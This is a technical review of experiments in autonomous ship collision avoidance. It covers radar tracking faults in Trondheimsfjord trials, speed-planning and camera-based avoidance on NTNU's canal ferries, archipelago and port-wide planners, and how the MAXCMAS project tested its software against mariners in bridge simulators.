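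Suppose the radar detects a real vessel in 80% of its sweeps (an invented figure) and stray echoes are rare. Each sweep without an echo then multiplies the odds that the vessel exists by 0.2. A probability of 99% falls to 95% after one missed sweep, 80% after two, 44% after three, 14% after four and 3% after five. The radar updated every 2.8 seconds, so the tracker would delete the track after 14 seconds, during which a boat at 10 knots covers 72 metres. The team could set the tracker to keep tracks through more missed sweeps, but false tracks would then last longer too.

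If the radar finds the vessel again, the tracker gives it a new identity number, so the guidance system treats it as a different vessel. Without a precaution, the boat might abandon its avoiding turn while the track is lost and then have to begin the turn again at closer range.

Kufoalor and colleagues therefore kept a separate list of vessels for the guidance. If the tracker deletes a track that has existed for only a short time, the list drops it at once, since it was probably false. An older track stays on the list for a while, and the smoothing filter predicts where the vessel would be. Its collision cost shrinks by the factor

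l = 5 / (t_lost)^q

where t_lost is the number of seconds since the loss, from 5 upwards, and q is a setting of at least 1. With q equal to 1, a vessel lost for 10 seconds counts half as much as before, and after 20 seconds a quarter. After a set time, or when the prediction becomes too uncertain, the list drops the vessel completely.

The reasoning is that the radar usually finds a real vessel again quickly, while a false detection does not return. Kufoalor and colleagues warn that at close range a vessel may turn sharply while it is lost and reappear far from its predicted position. The shrinking factor helps in that case, because the new track soon counts for more than the old prediction. However, the factor applies only to the collision cost, so as the formula stands, the full penalty for breaking a rule towards a lost vessel remains until it is removed from the list.

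### One tug on two tracks

The target vessels were the *Munkholmen II*, a 14-metre tug belonging to the Trondheim port authority, and the Ocean Space Drone 1, the former lifeboat from the 2017 trials. The Telemetron relied on its radar alone. Kufoalor and colleagues describe three encounters.

In one trial, the drone approached head-on while the tug crossed from starboard. The radar tracked the drone well. The tug's AIS messages confirmed that it sailed in a straight line, but the tracker produced two tracks for it, one short and one long. The guidance system could not identify both tracks as the same vessel, so it tried to avoid two vessels instead of one.

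For a time the short track lay in the Telemetron's path and seemed more dangerous than the long one, which veered well away. Then the tracker deleted the short track, just as the estimated course of the long one suggested that the tug was about to cross the Telemetron's path. Although the apparent danger had moved within a sweep or two, the Telemetron changed course only slightly.

Taking the worst case helps when one tug appears as two tracks, because only the worse track counts, whereas a formula that added up the vessels would count the tug twice. But a false track away from the tug can still rule out manoeuvres through clear water.

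The double track was unplanned, which makes it better evidence than a planned test of the same fault. Kufoalor and colleagues plausibly attribute the calm reaction to their precautions, but the boat may also have been on a course that happened to be acceptable for either track. They could test their explanation by replaying the recorded tracks through the program with one precaution switched off at a time.

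### Vessels that did not give way

In another encounter, one target vessel came head-on and the other crossed from port. Neither followed the rules. The tug moved at 6 knots and the drone at 5. The Telemetron, whose planned speed was 10 knots, made an early, clear turn to starboard, passed well clear of both on a nearly straight path, and then returned to its route. The radar tracked both vessels well, and the noise in the tracks had no visible effect.

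The Telemetron was much faster than either target vessel, so it had more ways to avoid them than a ship meeting vessels as fast as itself would have. The encounter also doesn't show whether the program can stand on when it should. The Telemetron was required to hold its course for the vessel coming from port, but it had to turn for the head-on vessel anyway. In the 2016 formula, the penalty for breaking a rule covers only head-on encounters and crossings in which own ship must give way. A stand-on vessel is kept on course mainly by the penalty for manoeuvring, which the penalty for a predicted collision can easily exceed. Johansen and colleagues suggest lowering the weight K when own ship has the right to stand on, which would make it wait longer before manoeuvring.

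The remaining encounter tested how the Telemetron reacts when one vessel helps avoid a collision and the other does not. The Telemetron was heading east. The tug approached from the north, on her port side, and later turned to starboard to give way. The drone crossed from starboard and held its course. The tug was going to return to its original course afterwards, so it and the Telemetron could have come dangerously close if the Telemetron had misread the turn.

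Waves made the Telemetron's course and speed fluctuate, and the radar estimates of both target vessels varied considerably. Kufoalor and colleagues compared these variations with the course changes the program ordered. They concluded that the orders followed real changes in the encounter and mostly not the noise.

They do not report how close the vessels came in any of the three encounters, so nobody can rank these runs against the 2017 ones or score them with the formulas from MIT. They also chose not to treat AIS as the target vessels' true position, because the messages seemed to arrive late, especially when a vessel was manoeuvring. The 2017 trials had used AIS this way, but their target vessel held a steady course, so a late message would have misplaced it along its line of travel with little effect on its estimated course. When target vessels turn, as the tug did, a trial needs a better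 reference, such as satellite positions logged on board.

### A challenge from outside

In the fjord trials, the researchers who had written the software also arranged the encounters, whereas the North Sea trials began with an "ASV Challenge" from Deltares, a Dutch research institute for water and the subsurface. Deltares posed the challenge through an initiative that involved the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management, the coastguard and the navy. *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Kufoalor, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a boat with MPC-based collision avoidance met the challenge. NTNU lists experiments off the Dutch port of Den Helder among those the Autosea project completed in 2017 and 2018.

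Tests set by outsiders matter because developers tend to know which encounters their program handles well and may favour them unintentionally. Some of the North Sea scenarios were emergencies in which other vessels made decisions that increased the risk of collision. The program weighed the predicted risk of collision and of breaking the COLREGs for each vessel, and chose the least bad manoeuvre.

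The boat received the other vessels' positions through AIS, so it avoided the duplicate tracks, false echoes and missed sweeps that had caused most of the difficulty in Trondheim. However, the AIS messages in Trondheim had been least reliable when the sender was manoeuvring, and a vessel that causes an emergency is often manoeuvring. If a message from a vessel travelling at 10 knots arrives ten seconds late, the vessel is already about 50 metres ahead of its reported position, and if it has begun to turn, its reported course is also out of date.

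The 2020 article concludes that the method can find safe solutions in challenging situations, and that "in most cases" its behaviour came close to what an experienced mariner would expect. In some cases it did not, even with AIS supplying the tracks. Finding a safe solution is a lower standard than behaving like a good mariner, because a boat can keep a safe distance and still turn so late or so oddly that another vessel's crew takes avoiding action. Johansen, who had proposed the method, and staff of Maritime Robotics were among the article's authors, so the conclusion comes from the developers.

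According to the same article, Deltares found that "the technical maturity of autonomous vessels is already more than expected". People in the Dutch shipping sector were much less confident. *Eindrapport onderzoek varende drones* (2019), the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's report on uncrewed vessels, drew on consultations with research institutes, manufacturers, waterway authorities and users. It concluded that large uncrewed vessels, generally those over 20 metres, were at least ten years away, though some companies hoped to be ready sooner. None of those consulted expected the problems of recognising objects and making decisions to be completely solved within ten years, even for small craft that sail without a person able to intervene at all times.

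The two findings can be reconciled. "More than expected" depends on what Deltares had expected, and a challenge like this can show that a boat copes with a particular set of encounters. The Dutch report called for technology that is *demonstrably* safe and robust, which requires evidence of how often a system fails. A set of successful encounters this small can't provide that evidence. The report also found that remotely controlled small craft, mostly used for inspection and maintenance, were already operating with little risk.

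### Combining AIS with radar

Radar and AIS have complementary faults, so it makes sense to use both. A radar echo carries no identity, which is why the tracker could show one tug as two vessels. An AIS message identifies its sender, so a combined tracker could merge two tracks that both lay close to the position in the message. Radar, in turn, can correct an AIS position that arrives late. The tracker needs the time of each measurement, because it would otherwise treat an old AIS position as evidence of a second vessel beside the radar echo.

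In the 2024 trials by Hem and colleagues, who again included Brekke and Kufoalor, the combined tracks were good enough for the boat's collision avoidance program to use without further processing. In 2019 the guidance had needed its own smoothing filter and list of lost vessels, so this is progress if it holds in heavier traffic. The boat sailed safely through the scenarios, and the team published its data, which lets others run their own trackers on the same encounters.

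However, the trials involved only two target vessels. The precautions against lost and duplicate tracks are still needed for craft without a transponder, such as the leisure craft that strayed into the 2017 trials.

Better tracks also do not show what another crew is about to do. NTNU's Autosit project, the successor to Autosea, aims to predict other crews' intentions using machine learning, AIS, radar and cameras. A 2025 article by Mahipala, Tengesdal, Rokseth and Johansen, listed on NTNU's *Trym Tengesdal* page, presents a method for predicting a vessel's path from the COLREGs, the risk of grounding and its planned route. Such predictions could replace the fixed 5-degree offset of 2019 with an estimate that depends on the situation. For instance, a vessel with a shoal to starboard is unlikely to turn that way, even if the rules require it.

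This work continued in 2026 with talks on predicting paths under the COLREGs, a new type of radar, and the relationship between compliance and safety, according to *News & Events* from SFI AutoShip, a research centre for autonomous ships at NTNU. A prediction that assumes vessels obey the rules will be most wrong about those that break them, as both target vessels did in the fjord. A program therefore still has to consider some less likely paths, and each one leaves own ship less water to manoeuvre in.

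## Small ferries and test boats in canals, ports and archipelagos

The guidance that Kufoalor and colleagues tested in the Trondheimsfjord used a safety distance of more than 185 metres. NTNU's small passenger ferries cross a canal on a route only about 100 metres long, so they cannot keep that far from passing boats. A ferry that made the large, early turn the COLREGs prefer would soon reach a quay. Rule 8 recommends turning without changing speed only where there is enough sea room, and it requires a vessel to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision.

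Autonomous vessels also get less warning in confined water, because bridges, piers and moored ships hide other vessels until they are close. *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* (2024), which uses planned ferries in the German port of Kiel as its example, notes that a passing container ship can block a ferry's view. It assumes that future autonomous ships will broadcast what they detect to one another. Without these broadcasts, a ferry has about 17 seconds to react to a boat that comes out from under a bridge 50 metres away and approaches at 3 metres per second. In that time, its software also has to distinguish the boat from the walls, floating docks and moored boats that the sensors detect.

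One advantage of small ferries is that they can stop. The milliAmpere 2, NTNU's 8.65-metre ferry for 12 passengers, travels at 3 knots, or about 1.5 metres per second, and its four swivelling thrusters let it hold its position in the middle of the canal. Its predecessor is the milliAmpere, a 5-metre prototype that Brekke, Eide and colleagues (2022) describe in *milliAmpere* as a test platform for several research projects since 2017. In the experiments in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), the smaller ferry normally moved at 2 knots and slowed to 1 knot for an anomaly.

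### Choosing when to cross

The milliAmpere 2 can avoid other boats without leaving its route. The method, which Emil Thyri and two NTNU colleagues published in 2020, plans only the ferry's speed along a fixed path that is clear of quays and other static obstacles.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the path is 100 metres long and the ferry travels at 1.5 metres per second. The software predicts that a boat coming along the canal will block the stretch between 40 and 60 metres from the start, from 25 to 40 seconds after departure. At its normal speed, the ferry would enter that stretch after 27 seconds and hit the boat or pass very close to it. To cross first, it would have to reach the 60-metre point within 25 seconds, which would require a speed of 2.4 metres per second, too fast for this ferry. It can instead wait at the quay for 13 seconds or cover the first 40 metres at 1 metre per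 second. Either way, it arrives after 80 seconds instead of 67.

The software solves this on a graph of distance along the path against time, where the slope of a line is the ferry's speed. The other boat appears as a forbidden area with two penalty areas around it. The software draws possible lines between the ferry's current position, the corners of the penalty areas and the end of the path. It then searches for the route with the lowest total penalty for departing from the normal speed and spending time in the penalty areas. If the tracker later shows that the other boat has changed course or speed so that the plan would lead to a collision, the software makes a new plan.

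Thyri and Breivik (2022), in *Collision avoidance for ASVs through trajectory planning*, mention a demonstration in a Trondheim canal in which the method ran continuously for three hours, from dock to dock. They consider the method effective for very short crossings but unsuited to more general traffic, because it cannot steer the ferry around anything. If a boat stops on the path, the ferry can only wait, and if a boat heads straight for the ferry, stopping does not get the ferry out of the way.

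### Finding a boat's position with a camera

In December 2022 the milliAmpere 2 used this method with only cameras to detect other boats. In *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*, Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues (2023) believe it was the first such system in the scientific literature. The ferry also carries radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the software used neither.

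A single camera image shows the direction of a boat but not its distance. The software gets the distance by assuming that the boat sits on the water surface. A neural network, YOLOv4, draws a box around each boat in the image. If the camera is a height h above the water and sees the boat's waterline at an angle α below the horizontal, the distance is

R = h / tan α

The full calculation also accounts for the lens and for the ferry's own position and tilt.

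This method becomes less accurate with distance because α becomes very small. In a hypothetical case with a camera 2 metres above the water and an error of a quarter of a degree in α, the software would misplace a boat 20 metres away by about a metre, and one 50 metres away by 5 or 6 metres. A boat 100 metres away could appear anywhere between 82 and 128 metres away. Doubling the camera's height would roughly halve these errors. Helgesen and colleagues identify the low position of the cameras as the main limit on accuracy.

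Like the Jetyak's software, the program then discards detections on land. It also discards those on the floating docks, because the docked boats could overload the tracker. As a result, the ferry can't track a boat that is casting off until it leaves the masked area. Finally, the program merges detections that are close together, so that a boat half in one camera's view and half in another's counts as one boat.

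### Six crossings in poor light

The target vessel was a 6-metre aluminium leisure boat, which was among the smallest vessels the team expected in the canal and had little contrast against the water. The daylight was weak, and it was snowing. In each of the six crossings, the boat got in the ferry's way at least once, and the ferry would have hit it without taking action.

| Crossing | What the target did | How the ferry responded |
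|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crossed ahead in mid-canal | Stopped at about 20 m and waited 15 seconds |
| 2 | Lay still on the ferry's path, then left under a bridge | Stopped at 30 m |
| 3 | Came out from under a bridge less than 50 m away, then ran parallel to the ferry's path | Stopped at 20 m, then manoeuvred again |
| 4 | Crossed directly ahead, early in the crossing | Made one avoiding manoeuvre |
| 5 | Crossed, made a U-turn and crossed again | Stopped, resumed, then manoeuvred again |
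| 6 | Came from under a bridge, turned away, then made a U-turn and cut in near the quay | Avoided a collision |

The table lists the distances at which the ferry reacted. The vessels may have come closer afterwards, because a stopped ferry does not move away from the other vessel. The article describes the ferry's response on crossing 6 in almost the same words as on crossing 5, so it is unclear exactly where the ferry stopped on crossing 6.

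Helgesen and colleagues call the tracking accurate in all six crossings but give no figures for the errors, although the target carried a satellite receiver that logged its position. In crossing 2 the tracker briefly lost the target, but the ferry stayed where it was until the track returned. Later in the same crossing, a false track made the ferry stop for a moment before docking. False alarms are less of a problem when a ferry avoids collisions by changing speed than when it steers, because a needless stop at 3 knots delays the ferry by a few seconds, while a needless swerve in a canal could create a new danger.

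Crossing 3 exposed a more serious fault. The ferry left the quay although the target was about to cross its path, and stopped only when the two were 20 metres apart. The eight cameras each took five images a second, more than the ferry's network could carry, and the system lost about 40% of the images. Such gaps especially affect new tracks. The tracker gives a new track a 20% probability of being real, uses it for avoidance only if that probability rises above 90%, and deletes it if the probability falls below 10%. With the 80% detection rate assumed in the previous section's radar example, a single miss would lower the probability from 20% to 5%, and the tracker would delete the track. Helgesen and colleagues think the ferry would very likely have waited at the quay if the tracker had confirmed the boat in time.

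The system also ignored the COLREGs, stopping even for boats coming from port, when it should have kept its course and speed. Helgesen and colleagues suggest identifying such encounters and leaving those boats out of the speed plan. That would prevent the unnecessary stops, but the ferry would then need a rule for adding a boat back if it fails to give way.

### A planner that can turn, tested in simulation

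On longer trips through a harbour, a ferry has to steer around other vessels as well as wait for them. Thyri and Breivik designed a planner for this, using a form of the model predictive control that the Telemetron used in open water. It plans ten minutes ahead, determines which COLREGs rule applies to each encounter, and places a region beside the other vessel that own ship may not enter. This is a hard limit, unlike the penalties in the fjord programs, so the planner cannot cross the region to shorten the route. The size of the region depends on the space available. In one simulated head-on encounter in a narrow passage, own ship passed about midway between the other vessel and the land.

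The planner also addresses a conflict between Rule 8 and the way many optimisers plan turns. Their cost functions penalise the square of the acceleration, so one sharp turn incurs a larger penalty than the same turn spread over several minutes. The optimiser therefore favours a long, gentle curve that another crew may not notice. To counter this, Thyri and Breivik reduce the acceleration penalty to 0.7% of its normal value during a 40-second window that opens two minutes before own ship would come critically close to the other vessel. The penalty for leaving the route also drops almost to zero until the vessels have passed.

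In a simulated trip with two give-way encounters, own ship made clear turns of about 60 degrees when the windows were used. Without them, it began the first manoeuvre gradually and then turned suddenly at close range.

Thyri and Breivik tested this planner only in simulation. They ran 1,312 open-water encounters, combining 32 courses for the target vessel with 41 sideways offsets, and then several harbour scenes with up to three other vessels. The vessel using the planner never collided or entered a forbidden region. In a few crossings where it had to give way, it turned slightly to port and passed ahead, though with enough room not to impede the other vessel.

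The simulator supplied the position and velocity of every vessel in own ship's line of sight, so there were no lost or false tracks like those in the canal. Calculation time is also a concern. It averaged 2 seconds in one harbour scene but reached 12 seconds in a very confined scene with four vessels, and a boat at 1.5 metres per second moves 18 metres in that time. Thyri and Breivik left full-scale tests with real tracking to future work. They had already tested the same regions on the water, but with a simpler method that reacted to the present situation without planning ahead.

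The two-minute window would not suit the canal, because the milliAmpere 2 crosses it in little more than a minute.

### Between islands, and at a smaller scale

An archipelago has more room than a canal, but the free water has an irregular shape that is hard to represent in an optimisation problem. Wingqvist, Olofsson and colleagues simplify this shape in *Collision Avoidance for ASVs in Archipelagos* (2024). Their planner starts from the boat's intended path and expands an area around it until the area meets an island or shallow. The area must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points inside it stays inside. A few straight edges can then replace a complicated coastline. This excludes some usable water, such as bays, but lets the computer solve the problem quickly.

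Inside this area, the planner looks for the fastest safe way to a point further along the route. It plans 25 steps of equal duration and chooses that duration, so it can slow the boat down when there is no room to go around another vessel. The minimum distance from other vessels shrinks in narrow water, down to a fixed limit. If the boat has to stand on, the planner temporarily replaces the winding route with a straight line, because following a bend between islands would change the boat's course.

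In a simulated crossing, the give-way boat slowed from 4.2 to 3.0 metres per second and passed 86.0 metres from the other boat, above the 75-metre minimum. In a simulation with three boats that all used the planner, the boats stayed at least 87.8 metres apart and none had to slow down. In both simulations, the boats changed course and speed instantly.

Wingqvist and colleagues then tried the planner on real boats off Västervik on the Swedish east coast. In the first experiment, they sent an uncrewed boat called a Piraya head-on towards a virtual target to show that the planner could work in real time. They had reduced the minimum distance to 20 metres to fit the test area, and the planner recalculated every 5 seconds instead of every 25.

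The second experiment used two very small boats, both running the planner. One had to give way and the other to stand on. The minimum distance was reduced to 10 metres, and the planner looked at most 50 metres ahead, compared with 1,200 in the simulations. Both boats planned correctly, but the give-way boat could not turn quickly enough to follow its plan, and the planner went into emergency mode. As with the Lisbon tanker, the distances had been scaled down without a matching reduction in the disturbances or the boat's response time.

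Wingqvist and colleagues consider the switch to emergency mode correct, because the boats no longer had room for a normal manoeuvre. But the emergency mode only replaces the region around the other vessel with a circle, so that the boat can pass on either side. It does not itself reduce speed, though the team agrees that this would help. The failure occurred because a boat needs time to turn. The simulations had left this out, so more simulations of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

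### One plan for every vessel in the port of Rostock

The boats described so far each had to predict what the others would do. In a port, a traffic centre could instead plan routes for all of them. Eisenblätter (2025), in *Automated Maneuvering of Networked Vessels in Confined Waters*, reports a trial of this idea in Rostock, Germany, from 7 to 9 May 2025. The vessels sent their positions and intended routes over the mobile phone network to a central computer, which sent back collision-free routes.

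The trial used two real vessels, the 52-metre research ship *Deneb* and the 3.44-metre uncrewed catamaran *Messin*. A third, the 7.35-metre catamaran *BeLa*, was under repair, so the team simulated it. The *Deneb* and the *BeLa* approached each other head-on in the navigation channel while the *Messin* left a berth and crossed their paths. The three vessels had to avoid each other within an area of about 300 by 300 metres, at no more than 4 knots.

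The central planner first planned joint routes for the two vessels meeting head-on, with each turning to starboard. It then kept those routes fixed and planned a route around them for the crossing vessel, the *Messin*, allowing it to arrive later. Under Rule 15 alone, one of the vessels in the channel would have had to give way to the *Messin*, but the team gave priority to the channel traffic, so the *Messin* slowed down. Vessels deciding separately might have disagreed about which principle applied, and a central plan removes that risk.

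The closest approach was about 55 metres, between the *Messin* and the simulated *BeLa*, against a required minimum of 50. The *Deneb* passed about 92 metres from the simulated *BeLa*. The two real vessels stayed at least about 168 metres apart, more than half the width of the area. The trial therefore shows that two very different hulls can follow a coordinated plan, but it provides less evidence about real vessels manoeuvring at close quarters.

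The *Deneb* stayed within 6.4 metres of its planned route. The *Messin* strayed by up to 11.4 metres, but this happened at the start, when it was moving very slowly. Under the test protocol, a deviation of 10 metres required an abort. The protocol also allowed automatic operation only in winds below 8 metres per second and with an operator on board who could take over.

The vessels did not detect each other during the manoeuvres. The lidar on the *Deneb* had a range of only about 100 metres in practice, and the one on the *Messin* was mounted low. Radar could pick up the *Messin* at up to 600 metres, but the team had no software to recognise vessels in radar data. In separate tests at distances of 10 to 100 metres, the lidar software recognised two small boats correctly but took several seconds.

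The plan therefore depends on vessels that report their own positions. A complex plan can also take about 90 seconds to calculate. A vessel at 4 knots moves 185 metres in that time, so the planner could not respond to a leisure boat that suddenly entered the area. Eisenblätter acknowledges that the method can account for unknown moving obstacles only to a limited extent.

### How often does the safety operator step in?

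Ferries in public service make far more trips than research boats, so they could provide the failure rates that the trials lack. For three weeks in September and October 2022, before the camera experiment, the milliAmpere 2 carried the public across the Trondheim canal with radar, lidar and a safety operator. Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues (2024) report almost 500 trips and more than 1,500 passengers in *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry*. Zeabuz, the NTNU spin-off responsible for the ferry's automation, reports 400 crossings.

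Neither total shows how many of those trips the ferry completed without help. Even 500 trips without an intervention would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one intervention in 167 trips, or about one a week at 24 trips a day. Alsos and colleagues describe data on how passengers and safety operators perceived trust and safety. After a second public trial in summer 2024, the team published *Questionnaire dataset about user experience of an autonomous ferry*, with answers from 146 people about their experience of the ferry and attitudes to it. Such surveys can show whether people are willing to board, but passengers may not notice a takeover that prevents a collision.

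In Stockholm, the MF *Estelle* has carried paying passengers since June 2023, also using Zeabuz's software. Euronews reported in *Self-driving electric commuter ferry takes to the water on its maiden voyage* (2023) that a captain on board oversaw the ferry while it drove itself. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) report that the ferry still has a single operator, who starts each trip on the 700-metre route. The ferry then raises its ramp, crosses and docks automatically, but the operator can take manual control. They do not report how often this happens.

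In 2024 a team in Trondheim supervised one crossing remotely, from a distance that New Atlas gives as about 600 kilometres. *Swedish Autonomous Ferry Triumphs in Remote Operation Test*, on the trade site Inspenet, mentions manual adjustments during the crossing. These could range from a small correction at the quay to avoiding another boat, so they can't be used as an intervention rate either.

*Challenges and opportunities in remote operations of automated passenger ferries* analyses the safety of moving the operator ashore, where one person could supervise several ferries, which would save money. The operator has to handle emergencies as well as watch for traffic. Costa and colleagues staged an exercise on the *Estelle* with a passenger overboard, a fire and a loss of remote control, and covered the bridge windows to imitate a control room ashore. The operator found the work calmer than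 drills on deck, but had "too many external links" to manage at the busiest moments, when a second ferry needing help to avoid a collision would have had to wait.

Norway may soon produce real figures on manual overrides. In April 2026, Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* described the contract for automated ferries between Lavik and Oppedal, which requires the operator to log every override. From 2027, the operator must run at least 10% of departures without human intervention, and must also run every departure that way for five consecutive days. By 2034, the requirements rise to 80% and 20 consecutive days. Missing the targets could cost the operator up to 240 million kroner.

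The penalties could distort the figures the log is meant to supply. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos of NTNU expect crews to act when the danger is clear, but warn that crews may hesitate when they are unsure. Overrides could then fall because the software had improved or because captains had become more reluctant to intervene, and readers could not tell which from the log alone.

The targets may also leave crews with less practice at docking by hand. The Norwegian Maritime Authority reports that on an automated car ferry run by Bastø Fosen, the officer in charge must dock by hand at least twice in every watch to keep up the skill. If such dockings count as interventions at Lavik–Oppedal, crews there could not practise them during the 20 days.

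## The same software in a bridge simulator and at sea

The override log planned for Lavik–Oppedal will cover only the encounters that occur on the route. In a bridge simulator, a team can stage dangerous encounters, with trained officers steering the other ships. The results are useful only if the software behaves much the same at sea, and the most direct way to check is to run the same program in both settings. The British MAXCMAS project tested its software on simulated bridges and then on an 11-metre uncrewed boat. A Turkish and Norwegian team tested a program called ColAv_GA in a bridge simulator in İzmir and then in the Trondheimsfjord.

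Rolls-Royce led MAXCMAS, which ran from August 2015 to the end of 2017. Queen's University Belfast wrote the avoidance algorithm. Atlas Elektronik UK supplied the ARCIMS, a military boat used mainly against sea mines. Warsash Maritime Academy, which trains ships' officers, provided simulators and mariners, and Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, worked on risk and software assurance.

### A swarm of candidate detours

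*A Multiobjective Optimization Approach for COLREGs-compliant Path Planning of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Hu, Naeem and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithm. The algorithm compares DCPA and TCPA with two limits, which depend on the vessel and the waters. In one simulated head-on encounter, the limits were 1 nautical mile and 12 minutes. If both values fall within the limits, the software works out which rule applies and plans a detour through one extra waypoint. It describes the detour by the new course, the speed and the time until the ship reaches the waypoint.

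To find good values, the software uses particle swarm optimisation. Fifty random candidates, called particles, move through the range of possible detours in 40 rounds. In each round, a candidate's values x change by

step = ω × (previous step) + c₁r₁ × (own best − x) + c₂r₂ × (group's best − x)

where ω, c₁ and c₂ are settings and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each candidate therefore drifts towards the best detour it has tried so far and towards one of the best that the whole swarm has found. Unlike the NTNU program with its 39 fixed manoeuvres, the swarm can settle on any course, but nothing guarantees that it finds the best one.

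The software ranks detours first by whether they remove the risk of collision. Among those that do, it ranks a change of course alone above any change of speed, because other crews can see it more easily. It compares safety margin, smoothness and length only when two detours tie on both criteria.

With this order, the ship does not slow down if a turn alone meets the limits, even if slowing down would increase the safety margin. The MIT kayaks, which add up scores, could slow down in that case. In a simulated crossing in open water, the ship only turned. When the team repeated the encounter in a narrow area, no turn alone was enough, so the ship turned and halved its speed.

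The software picks the smoothest of the remaining detours, which tends to have a small turn that only just meets the limits. In the crossing from the earlier sections, the closest approach is 23 minutes away. With limits of 1 mile and 12 minutes, the software would do nothing for 11 minutes. It would then need a turn of about 33 degrees to pass 1 mile away, ignoring the time the ship takes to turn. An officer who turned at once would need only about 16 degrees.

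The search has to finish within 2 seconds. If it has found no safe detour by then, the software stops the ship, unless stopping would cause a collision. Hu and colleagues say this never happened in the bridge simulations or the sea trials.

### Mariners on the other bridges

Warsash has six networked bridge simulators, and the team installed the software on one of them. *Autonomous COLREGs Compliant Ship Navigation, Using Bridge Simulators and an Unmanned Vessel* (Mediavilla Varas, Caharija and colleagues, 2016) proposed putting qualified watch officers on the other bridges for simple encounters, and chief mates or masters for harder ones. The exercises were to range from open water to heavy traffic and failing sensors.

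The first trials were simpler, with only one target vessel in each encounter. *MAXCMAS Project* (Mediavilla Varas, Hirdaris and colleagues, 2017) reports 36 encounters in which an instructor controlled the target from another room. Depending on the encounter, the target held its course, turned to either side or broke the rules, and the software received good or poor sensor data. Assessors checked whether the software detected the target in time, chose the right rule, acted early and clearly, kept a safe distance and returned to its route. They also had a weighted score based on the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time to reach it (TCPA).

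A failed item counted as a failure of the system only if the fault remained in later trials. This is a sensible way to develop software, but a system that passes after repairs may still fail in untested encounters. The software responded correctly to targets that followed the rules or held their course, but the developers had to change it to handle targets that broke the rules. The new version uses a target's past behaviour to determine whether the target is complying. If the target is not, the software drops the rule for that type of encounter and searches for any safe manoeuvre. With this change, it met the criteria in the one-on-one trials. Mediavilla Varas and colleagues do not report the passing distances or how many encounters the software failed before the change.

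Hu and colleagues describe one encounter in a channel in San Francisco Bay at most about a mile wide. Own ship began to overtake on the target's starboard side. The target should have held its course but turned to starboard, towards own ship, and the software responded by turning own ship to starboard a second time. The software overtakes to starboard when it can, which Hu and colleagues regard as good seamanship. Eriksen and colleagues preferred to overtake on the port side, to leave the other vessel room to turn to starboard.

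*Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* (Salter, 2018) describes the project from the Warsash mariners' perspective. They assessed more than 300 encounters, including re-creations of past incidents and exercises from accredited training courses. In some, crews in adjacent simulators steered the other vessels. Salter does not give a pass rate but reports that, in encounters with these crews, people tended to alter course earlier than the software did. The team could correct this by raising the limit on time to closest point of approach (TCPA). Salter believes that most mariners on a ship of about 200 metres would turn at least 12 minutes before the closest approach.

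A scripted target could not have revealed this difference, because it turns at a set time or not at all. Suppose two ships meet head-on, and the officer on one turns 15 minutes before the closest approach while the software on the other waits until 12. For three minutes, the officer faces a ship that seems to be ignoring Rule 14, and may turn further or slow down. The early turn may also remove the risk before the software reaches its time limit. The ships then pass safely, but own ship never turns and the other crew carries out the whole manoeuvre.

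People also disagree about which rule applies, whereas a scripted target follows its designer's interpretation. When two ships are on slightly converging courses, Salter notes, one crew may think the other ship is overtaking while the other crew treats the encounter as a crossing, so each expects the other to give way. Salter compares this to the 1970 collision between the *Pacific Glory* and the *Allegro*, which took no action until a minute before they hit. The Warsash mariners also could not agree on a table of which rules should take priority.

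In the first 36 trials, an instructor controlled the target and could have reacted to the software, but the instructor's job was to create a particular encounter. An officer on another bridge wants to get past safely, and so may do something the test's designers did not think of. But the officers know they are in a simulator, and may take more risks or pay closer attention than they would on a night watch.

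### "Indistinguishable" from a good seafarer

Rolls-Royce's *MAXCMAS success suggests COLREGs remain relevant for autonomous ships* (March 2018) described the project's collision avoidance as "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour". Eshan Rajabally, who led the project, said the team had confirmed this by having Warsash instructors assess the software exactly as they would a person.

This assessment can show that the software meets a standard set for people. To show that its behaviour is indistinguishable from a human officer's, assessors would have to compare recorded manoeuvres by officers and software without knowing which were which. Neither the press release nor the project's technical papers describe such a test. Salter's observation suggests that assessors might have been able to tell the software from the officers by when it turned, at least with the settings used then. The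 instructors were not independent, because Warsash was a partner in the project and its mariners had helped turn the rules into code.

Solent University, which the academy belongs to, says the software also handled conflicting duties towards several vessels, limited visibility and traffic separation schemes, but it gives no results for these situations.

There is even less evidence from the sea. According to Rolls-Royce, trials on the ARCIMS demonstrated collision avoidance "under true platform motion, sensor performance and environmental conditions". Mediavilla Varas and colleagues had used the same words in 2017 to describe the aim of trials that had not yet taken place. The press release does not include the number of encounters or how close the vessels came. Hu and colleagues mention the sea trials only in passing.

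At Portland Harbour in southern England, the team planned for the ARCIMS to avoid virtual targets first, then real boats that transmitted their satellite positions, and finally targets that it detected with its own sensors. This was a good plan because each stage would add one source of error, so the team could have traced a change in behaviour to its cause. The team chose six encounters that it was also testing in simulation: a fixed object, a head-on meeting, a crossing from each side, overtaking and being overtaken. If the partners carried out the whole plan, they have the paired simulator and sea results that are missing from their publications.

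Even paired results would need care, because the swarm uses random numbers. Mediavilla Varas and colleagues acknowledge that the same encounter can produce a different detour each time, although the assessment of risk and the choice of rule do not vary. A difference between one run at sea and one in the simulator may therefore come from this randomness alone. Before attributing a difference to the sea, the team would have to repeat the encounter many times in the simulator to find out how much the detours normally vary.

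BMT's *New collaboration advances autonomous maritime navigation* (2025) reports a more recent test of the ARCIMS's navigation software, but does not say whether the software descends from MAXCMAS. BMT, an engineering consultancy, ran it in a simulator with specialist navigators and encounters chosen to expose unusual faults. Ian Renton of Atlas Elektronik UK, who had worked on MAXCMAS, was pleased to hear that the boat made safe decisions, but said the tests had also found areas to improve. The UK's Naval Authority uses independent reports of this kind to set the conditions in which a naval craft may operate. Simulator evidence can support this kind of limited permission much better than it can support a general claim about seamanship.

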